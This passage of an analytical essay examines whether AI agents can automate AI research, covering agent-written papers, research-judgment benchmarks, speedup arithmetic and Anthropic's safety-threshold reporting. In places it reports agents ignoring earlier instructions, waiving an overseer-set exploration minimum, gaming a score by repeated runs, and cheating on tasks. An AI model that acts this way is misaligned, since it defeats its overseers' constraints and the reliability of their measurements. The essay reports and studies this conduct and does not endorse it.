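| Ignoring earlier instructions | Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit |

The failures reinforced each other. Both agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it quickly on too little data and rejected it. They repeated this with the next one, and so ended up with their weakest ideas. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues had seen this in trial runs and set a minimum exploration time, but it didn't work, partly because another agent could waive it.

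The AI reviewers noticed many of the problems that the human graders later raised. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it listed the serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer.

AI models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, a lab could use AI reviews to score work that otherwise has no score, and train models on those scores. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their experiment can't establish this. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

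### How much two rejected papers can show

The study covers only two papers and five runs, including the trial runs and a later repeat. That is far too few to estimate how often agents succeed at such projects, since agents with a 20% success rate would still fail twice in a row 64% of the time. The study is more informative about how the agents failed, because the same problems appeared in every run.

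The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves. They might have been harsher, or less open to a different approach, than blind reviewers who hadn't worked on the questions. Blind review has serious problems too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted. Grader bias could easily explain a difference of about a point on a six-point scale, but it doesn't explain why the agents stopped exploring after a few hours or left most of their money unspent.

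Some members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which may have influenced the study's design and interpretation, as they acknowledge. They released the reviews and most of the records, and included collaborators with other views. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or held too firmly to their first conclusions.

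A better harness might have helped. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, mentions experts who think stricter constraints would prevent some of the failures. The evidence for this is mixed. The weak-to-strong agents did worse with a prescribed workflow, though they could use a metric to see when an idea was failing. Kirgis and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 revise their instructions after the trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems.

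They then repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It found a real dataset for its tests, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data. But it again produced no new contribution and ended with a negative result.

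Encouragingly, both Opus 4.8 agents abandoned their attractive initial claims when experiments contradicted them, and neither tried to present a weak result as a strong one. The agents in InnovationEval did nearly the opposite. The models differed, but so did the incentives. InnovationEval's agents had a score to raise and could raise it by repeating runs.

### Research detours

Grading whole projects takes a lot of resources, so several groups have tried to test research judgment one decision at a time. Anthropic used real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the session before it got back on track. Anthropic then gave a model only the work up to that moment and asked it to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was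 shown how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Anthropic takes the improvement as an early sign that models are getting better at the judgments that research depends on.

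The 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because every moment in the test was one where the researcher had chosen badly. Anthropic also tested 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose these two groups were representative of all decisions, and that a fraction *q* of researchers' decisions were detours. The model would then win

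0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of all comparisons, which exceeds one half only if *q* is above 68%. Researchers who went wrong that often wouldn't get much done. Many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so this is only a rough guide.

The judge, a Claude model, might favor suggestions from other Claude models, but a strongly biased judge would not have sided with people 80% of the time in the second set of moments. Hindsight is harder to correct for. The judge had the outcome of the researcher's choice, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge had to estimate its outcome.

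A model that wins a third of the time or more can still be useful as an adviser. If a researcher can recognize a better suggestion, asking the model takes only a few seconds and prevents some wasted work. An agent working alone has to choose well many times in a row without that help.

### Predicting what experts prefer

TASTE tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Reliable answers to this question are hard to get. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, to rate them. When two researchers independently compared the same proposals, they agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

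Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. Overall agreement did not improve and was 49% afterward. It rose to 68% only for ratings in which the researcher reported strong confidence. The benchmark keeps only confident ratings that differ by at least two points on a five-point scale, so the experts' 77% accuracy applies to the clear cases. For most pairs of proposals, the researchers gave no consistent answer for a model to match.

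Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of any model, 60%, when its thinking time was unlimited. At its lowest setting it scored 48%. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above chance, and the other models did no better than chance. Some of their mistakes seem fixable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite a warning against this in the instructions. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

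TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. A model with unusually good judgment would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with the experts. There is no sign that this is happening to current models, but as models improve, the benchmark will become less useful for distinguishing good judgment from conventional judgment.

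### Comparing decisions with published papers

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 152 papers that the ICLR conference had selected for talks. It divided each paper into three tasks. In the first, an agent proposed ideas based on a general direction and the papers that the original researchers had cited. In the second, it planned experiments for the original idea, and in the third, it wrote the paper from the results. An AI judge then compared the agent's work with a list of elements from the original, giving 1 for each element it found, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a miss.

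| Task | What the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an idea | Cited papers and a general direction | 0.29 for the best idea per paper, 0.15 for all ideas |
| Plan the experiments | The original idea | 0.36 |
| Write the paper | The idea, the plan and the results | 0.65 |

The agents came closer to the original when people had already made more of the decisions. Even in the best idea for each paper, the judge fully matched 42% of the elements that described the original problem and 12% of those that described the method. About 78% of the agents' ideas combined parts of the cited papers. In a smaller sample checked by hand, 17 of 20 did so, while none of the corresponding human ideas did. Li and colleagues had found that agents also tended to combine known techniques when they worked on scored tasks.

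These scores measure similarity rather than quality, so an agent can score 0.15 with an idea that would have worked. Two good researchers who read the same papers might propose different ideas. This matters less for writing the paper, because the findings leave fewer reasonable choices. The main agent also ran on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, because newer models might have been trained on the papers. This problem affects any test based on published research and makes the newest models the hardest to test.

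### Designing experiments on a fixed problem

The best result for AI judgment so far comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026). The problem is fixed, so the test covers only the part of research taste that concerns experiments and their results. The model being tested chooses the experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every test, writes the code. This separates judgment from programming skill, which most tests of research agents measure together.

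Each of the eight tasks has a limit of 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever runs out first. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert's attempt as the baseline. A model that reaches the baseline score with half the compute gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 is probably better than the best expert on these tasks, but perhaps only slightly.

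The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores have continued to double about every 15 months. The two measures can differ this much because later progress on a problem usually takes more compute. Suppose every doubling of compute adds 5 points to a score, and the expert reaches 70 after 40 hours. A model that reaches 70 after 17.4 hours is 2.3 times as fast as the expert, so its multiplier is 2.3. If it continues for the full 40 hours, it ends at 76, only 9% higher. Labs that are short of compute may care more about the multiplier, but the final score is a better guide to whether a model finds solutions that people miss.

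Models did worse on TASTE, where they barely beat chance. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in that test, which may explain part of the difference. The tasks also differ. In TASTE, models judge proposals that nobody has tried, while in TasteVal the model has a score to improve and can run an experiment, see the result and correct its course. Current models may well be much better at choosing the next experiment when they can learn from the last one than at deciding in advance which project deserves months of work.

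TasteVal is also evidence against treating research judgment as a single human advantage. If the result holds up on more tasks, agents can already do much of a project's experimental design once someone has chosen the problem and the measure of success. But TasteVal has a small compute limit. InnovationEval gave its agents 75 times as many GPU-hours and still found no useful invention, though it did not test Opus 5.5.

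### Newer models on less structured work

FrontierML, a November 2026 benchmark from the company Synthetic Sciences, requires agents to devise their own experiments and ways of evaluating the results, including the metric. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that agents get 12 hours and access to H100 chips for each of the benchmark's 25 machine learning research challenges. All five models in the first test fell below the target.

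Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and graphic design. Staff judge the results by the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in which none met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI does not build frontier models, so its projects only loosely resemble a lab's. But no program can reliably score a research plan, and on such work the newest models still need a person to find and repair what is missing.

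## How far does success on scored tasks predict the automation of AI research?

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, was one of the first large comparisons between AI agents and human experts in AI research. It used seven scored tasks, including speeding up a kernel, repairing a language model with scrambled internal data, and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large model. A program scored solutions on a scale where the starting solution got 0 and METR's own strong solution got 1. The 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts in total.

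With two hours in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts of which only the best counted, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents tried solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts but gained less from extra time. METR cautioned that the tasks had clearer goals and shorter feedback loops than real research, so an agent that matched experts on them might still do much worse in a lab.

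RE-Bench's agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are now far out of date. Recent models beat the best human results on many of Anthropic's scored tests, yet in September the company did not consider its newest model close to replacing its researchers. This is the situation METR warned about, and people disagree about what comes next.

### Anthropic's case for automation

Anthropic bases its case on the view that most progress is incremental, since ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. If agents did the incremental work, progress would depend mostly on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly it gets results. If this is right, a scored task is a small version of ordinary research, and success on it should be a strong predictor of how far AI research can be automated.

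Anthropic's argument doesn't require agents to have good judgment. The company estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If the share is 5%, a researcher who hands over the rest could in principle direct 20 times as much work. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who supervised it estimated that a person would have needed four years.

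Anthropic also thinks research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. In May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. This is real progress, but a Claude model judged whether it had succeeded, and many such tasks have results that are easy to recognize, such as a program that no longer crashes. Anthropic concedes that more compute and data may be unable to produce a great researcher's judgment.

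The weakest step in the argument is the inference that incremental work can be automated. A small improvement to a training method can still need an expensive test and a difficult decision about the result. When the loss jumped during Marin's 32B run, the team didn't need a new idea on the scale of the transformer, but it had to decide whether to continue, and it had no quick test that could settle the question.

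### Why easy checking helps twice

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an April post about software engineering (SWE), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research argues that agents succeed on scored work because easy checking helps both in training and at run time. In training, the developer can reward good solutions automatically and measure whether a new training method works. At run time, the agent can write its own tests and keep fixing whatever fails, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project.

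Greenblatt sees a drop in performance when agents can't check their own work, and a much smaller further drop when developers can't check it either. This matters for research because a lab that already knows the results of past large runs could train a model to predict them, but an agent planning the next run would still have no quick way to check its prediction.

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Greenblatt put the horizon in March 2026 at between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas Greenblatt had expected about 4 times.

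Greenblatt also ran agents on two software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that was just as easy to check, but whose starting point people had already optimized, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They struggled to find good ideas and choose between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Easy checking was therefore not enough to give agents a long time horizon in research.

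The software results still led Greenblatt to nearly double the estimated probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. Full automation means that firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) instead lowered Greenblatt's estimated probability of full automation within three years to about half of what it had been at the start of that year.

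Evidence since April suggests that 30% may be too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has sped up by about 2 times and thinks AI is responsible for most of the increase.

Greenblatt does not think most AI research is easy to check. The tasks that are easy to check include writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise description, building internal tools and testing prompts on a good benchmark. Much of the work on full-scale training code is harder to check, because confirming that it is correct and efficient requires expensive runs. The argument for a large effect also depends on the claim that much of today's progress comes from fairly uninteresting research. If so, very fast engineers with mediocre taste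 would speed up progress considerably, and agents may soon resemble such engineers.

### Do the conditions for hill-climbing predict success?

Some of METR's tasks are easier to check than others, so they can be used to test this explanation. In 2026 one researcher used them to study whether agents do unusually well on tasks that allow hill-climbing, defined by the same three conditions as earlier: an easily computed proxy for the score, fine-grained scoring and little risk of having to start over.

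GPT-5.4 explored each task and rated it on about 25 properties, most of them yes or no. The researcher then compared four models' average success rate on each task with the rate expected from how long the task takes a person. For example, if the models usually succeed on 50% of eight-hour tasks but succeed 70% of the time on one of them, that task is 20 percentage points easier for AI than expected.

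The analysis found no clear link. The effects were small and uncertain, and for one of the three properties that had seemed most promising, the effect was the opposite of what was expected. Only one property, whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, was statistically significant, and only barely, on one of three measures. With so many properties tested, one such result could easily occur by chance.

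This is weak evidence against Greenblatt's explanation, because METR's tasks are all software problems that a program can grade, so the study could not compare them with other kinds of tasks. The yes-or-no ratings also discard detail, and the AI model that assigned them may have got some wrong. An agent that cheated scored zero, even if it could have solved the task honestly. The researcher still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of tasks, and suspects that both hill-climbing and similarity to the training tasks contribute. But the result suggests that nobody can yet reliably predict an agent's success from a short list of a task's properties.

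### Lambert's case against rapid automation

Lambert expects agents to take over much of the scored work but doubts that this will make progress accelerate indefinitely. In Interconnects, he calls the likely outcome "lossy self-improvement", in which models help build their successors but friction keeps the gains from compounding.

Agents do well at improving a single metric, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. The number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of ideas. If a lab wants to combine 20 changes and tracks 30 test scores, there are 190 pairs of changes, and each pair could conflict on any of the scores, which makes 5,700 possible conflicts. The lab can't test all of these in a large model, so someone has to guess which ones matter. An agent's success at improving one score is weak evidence that it can make these guesses well.

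Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and somewhat more from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions, as Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents did until people gave them different starting points. Lab leaders will probably not let agents decide on their own how to spend billions of dollars' worth of compute.

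Parts of this argument have good replies. Anthropic's agents have improved several safety benchmarks at once, though a frontier model has to satisfy many more measures. Greenblatt's fast engineers with mediocre taste would also be valuable even if they never learned to combine many ideas, because people could combine them instead.

Lambert concedes that agents are already automating engineering and will go on to handle hyperparameters, minor experiments and some choices about a model's design. Lambert therefore disagrees with Anthropic less about what agents will soon be able to do than about how much progress depends on everything else. Lambert expected 2026 to bring a huge step without a lasting takeoff, so a single doubling of the pace is compatible with this view, but a pace that keeps rising would not be. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration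 over the next year.

### What people measure improves faster

Labs optimize for the abilities they can measure. Training toward a benchmark raises the score on that benchmark most, helps less on similar tests, and may do little for abilities that nobody knows how to test. Published trends cover only abilities that people can measure, and what makes an ability hard to measure also makes it hard to train. Extending these trends to research judgment will therefore tend to overestimate how fast it will improve.

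*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about whether success on automated tasks predicts the automation of AI research. Some saw the growing share of automated tasks as a sign that the rest would follow. Others thought that agents were automating tasks that are unusually easy to define and assess, in which case rapid progress only means that a lab reaches the next obstacle sooner. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the question in advance, because a bottleneck that hasn't appeared yet may not exist or may appear later.

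Taste could improve much more slowly than performance on scored tasks. Greenblatt suspects that taste comes mainly from pretraining, except in areas where developers train heavily on the task itself, and that pretraining improves at a third to half the speed of AI overall. Suppose that performance on scored tasks doubles every four months and taste doubles every eight to twelve. After two years, performance on scored tasks would be 64 times as high, but taste only four to eight times.

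Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further and argues that an AI improving itself against benchmarks inside a data center would appear to approach superintelligence while its gains failed to carry over to the outside world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed's main examples are jobs outside AI research, such as managing a large company, for which labs lack the data that models would need for practice. But AI research aims to produce models that are useful outside the lab, so an automated lab would need some way to learn whether its next model was really better or only scored higher.

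One reply is that people keep finding ways to measure more of AI research. When Toner and colleagues published their report in January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for generating research ideas or setting research strategy. InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations now cover some of this work. Agents did badly on both, which supports the claim that judgment lags, but labs can use such results to start training against the weakness. On TasteVal, which scores the design of experiments, the compute advantage of the best models has been doubling every three months.

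Labs may also have good reasons to leave judgment for later. If a team has more promising ideas than it has time to test, it gains most from making its engineers faster, and it can use the time saved to work on judgment. Pretraining can also improve abilities that nobody has targeted. Greenblatt thought pretraining might advance especially fast in 2026 and that poor taste could become less of an obstacle quite quickly.

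The direction of the bias seems well established to me from the evidence above, but its size is not.

### Amdahl's law

Anthropic and Lambert both appeal to Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to estimate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If *p* is the scored share of the work and *s* is how many times faster agents do it, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

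Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 80 are scored work, and agents do the scored work ten times as fast. That work now takes 8 hours and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 hours and the speedup is about 3.6. Even if the scored work took no time, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speedup can't exceed 5.

| Scored share of the work | Agents 3x as fast | 10x | 100x | Ceiling |
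|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The 95% row matches Anthropic's argument if direction-setting takes 5% of the work and is the only part without a score. The 45% row uses the share of time that speedrun contributors spent on tuning in the four records they described in enough detail. They had a perfectly clear target but spent more than half their time on things other than tuning, although some of that exploration also used the score.

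The share of research work that has a score makes a modest difference to the overall speedup if agents do that work three times as fast, and a very large difference if they do it 100 times as fast. Each new record on scored tasks is therefore less informative than the last about how soon AI research will be automated. When 80% of the work has a score, going from 10 to 100 times as fast raises the overall speedup only from 3.6 to 4.8. Raising the scored share from 80% to 95% while agents stay 10 times as fast nearly doubles the overall speedup, from 3.6 to 6.9.

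### When the shares change

The scored share is fixed in Amdahl's law, but labs can increase it by building tests for work that had none. In the example above, raising the share from 80% to 90% increases the speedup from 3.6 to 5.3, while making the agents twice as fast increases it only to 4.2. A good new benchmark can therefore speed up a lab's research more than faster agents would, if it measures the right thing.

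The automated share of the work can also fall. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. Code review at Anthropic is one example. The company's staff also now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. If the agents' work on the 100-hour project creates another 10 hours of review, the project takes 38 hours instead of 28, and the speedup drops to 2.6.

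People may also get faster at the unscored work, because agents can plot results, find related papers or suggest the next experiment without replacing anyone's judgment. If this help doubles their speed, the unscored work takes 10 hours instead of 20, and the whole project takes 18. That is a speedup of 5.6, above the ceiling of 5 that applies when the unscored work takes 20 hours.

### When compute is limited

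The formula also assumes that the lab has enough chips to test everything its agents produce. In the model described earlier, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute is held constant, a labor speedup of 3.6 makes progress about 2.0 times as fast, and a speedup of 6.9 makes it about 2.9 times as fast. The two ceilings fall from 5 and 20 to about 2.4 and 5.2.

A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for the extra research compute that a lab would want to provide. The effects of AI and compute are hard to separate, since the extra compute is valuable partly because agents can use it.

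### When experiments replace judgment

Amdahl's law treats every project as needing a fixed amount of human judgment, but a lab might be able to substitute more experiments for some of that judgment. Suppose 20% of a good researcher's ideas work, compared with 5% of an agent's. The researcher needs an average of five tests per success, and the agent needs 20. The agent's 15 extra tests cost $750 at $50 per test, which is less than a day of a researcher's pay, but $7.5 million at $500,000 per test.

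Greenblatt has made this trade in practice, compensating for agents' poor taste by having them do projects much more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work. Greenblatt also considers a hypothetical in which agents do easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, but don't improve in any other way. AI progress would then probably accelerate massively through some new route, such as huge numbers of small experiments. If 80% of today's work had a score, Amdahl's law would still limit the speedup to fivefold, because it assumes that research keeps its present form.

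Anthropic's code output gives a rough test of the fixed-proportions assumption. The typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time and each project still needed the same mix of work, even instant coding would only double the number of projects finished and the amount of code merged. Under the same assumption, an eightfold increase would require coding to have taken at least 87.5% of the engineer's time.

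In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa considers other explanations for this evidence. Engineers may now write code where they used to manage without it, or write code of little value because working with agents is fun. If code and other work contribute equally and can partly replace each other, an eightfold rise in code alone multiplies research value by √8, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Even so, the eightfold rise shows that engineers have changed what they do as well as how quickly they do it.

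### What a doubling of progress would imply

METR's estimate for Anthropic lets us apply this reasoning in reverse, inferring from the observed pace of progress what work agents must be doing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the fact that a model's abilities depend on both training compute and compute multipliers. If each used to account for half of progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, multipliers must arrive three times as fast for overall progress to double.

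Researchers also need compute to find those multipliers. Cotra assumes that labor and compute matter about equally, so labor productivity has to grow by the square of the gain in multipliers. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that gain at 2 to 3 times, which requires labor to be 4 to 9 times as productive. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

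By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain in labor requires agents either to do at least 90% of the old work, even if they do it instantly, or to do less and also speed up the rest. Either would mean that AI is useful in research well beyond kernels and hyperparameters.

But the result depends heavily on compute. Suppose that software progress has tripled and that agents do scored work ten times as fast but don't help with anything else. If research compute grew only at its old rate, the formula above would require 7.4 times the labor, which implies a scored share of about 96%. If compute grew in proportion to labor, tripling both would be enough, and the implied share would be about 74%. An outsider can't tell which figure is closer without knowing how Anthropic's research compute has grown.

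The doubling is also uncertain. METR measured it mainly with an index of benchmark scores, which may improve faster than everything else. METR had further evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of that had several plausible interpretations.

Some forecasters have nevertheless changed their views sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. They roughly mean that a company would choose its automated researchers over the world's best human researchers working without AI, if it could have only one of the two. Before METR's report, the forecaster most optimistic about AI progress gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

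The same group had already reduced its reliance on scored tasks. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They prefer to estimate how many times faster AI makes engineers at frontier labs, subtract 1, and extrapolate the trend in the result. If engineers are now 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, they will be 2 times as fast in six months, 3 times in a year and 5 times in 18 months. This speedup is closer to what the forecasters want to know, but much harder to measure than a test score.

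### How system cards judge automation

Anthropic faces the same choice of evidence when it decides whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. It publishes much of its reasoning in risk reports and in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Cotra explains that, in the policy that took effect in July 2026, the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" has two parts. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than more compute or other resources.

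Scored tasks are most useful for showing that a model is well below such a threshold. An agent that can't improve a small training program as much as a person can in a day is unlikely to replace that person. But an agent that does better may still be unable to replace them, because the job includes much that the test leaves out. As models passed its tests, Anthropic therefore had to give more weight to staff surveys and the overall pace of progress.

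In a March 2026 survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic considers this estimate somewhat too high. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved enormously since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at estimating their effect.

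It is also unclear what "four times as much" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict definition, under which AI gives a 4x gain if Anthropic would be equally happy with staff who had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour, at everything from coding to meetings. Greenblatt thought a gain that large very unlikely and guessed about 1.55x, with low confidence. Under the earlier formula, with compute constant, a 4x gain gives 2.1 times the software progress and a 1.55x gain only 1.3 times, so whether a lab seems close to a doubling can depend on how one survey question is interpreted.

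In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of such a survey in its February risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility of a substantial acceleration of research before full automation. The report also relied on internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, but much of that evidence is not public, as METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

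Tracking the pace of progress avoids the problems of surveys, but it doesn't show why the pace changed. When Claude Mythos Preview proved much stronger than its predecessors, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It could not publish the details without revealing the advances. By September, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before.

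Better tests may not soon make success on scored tasks a better predictor of the automation of AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

People with access to much of the same evidence disagree about whether Anthropic's models have crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the early warning threshold. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted evidence, thinks Anthropic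 has already met it.
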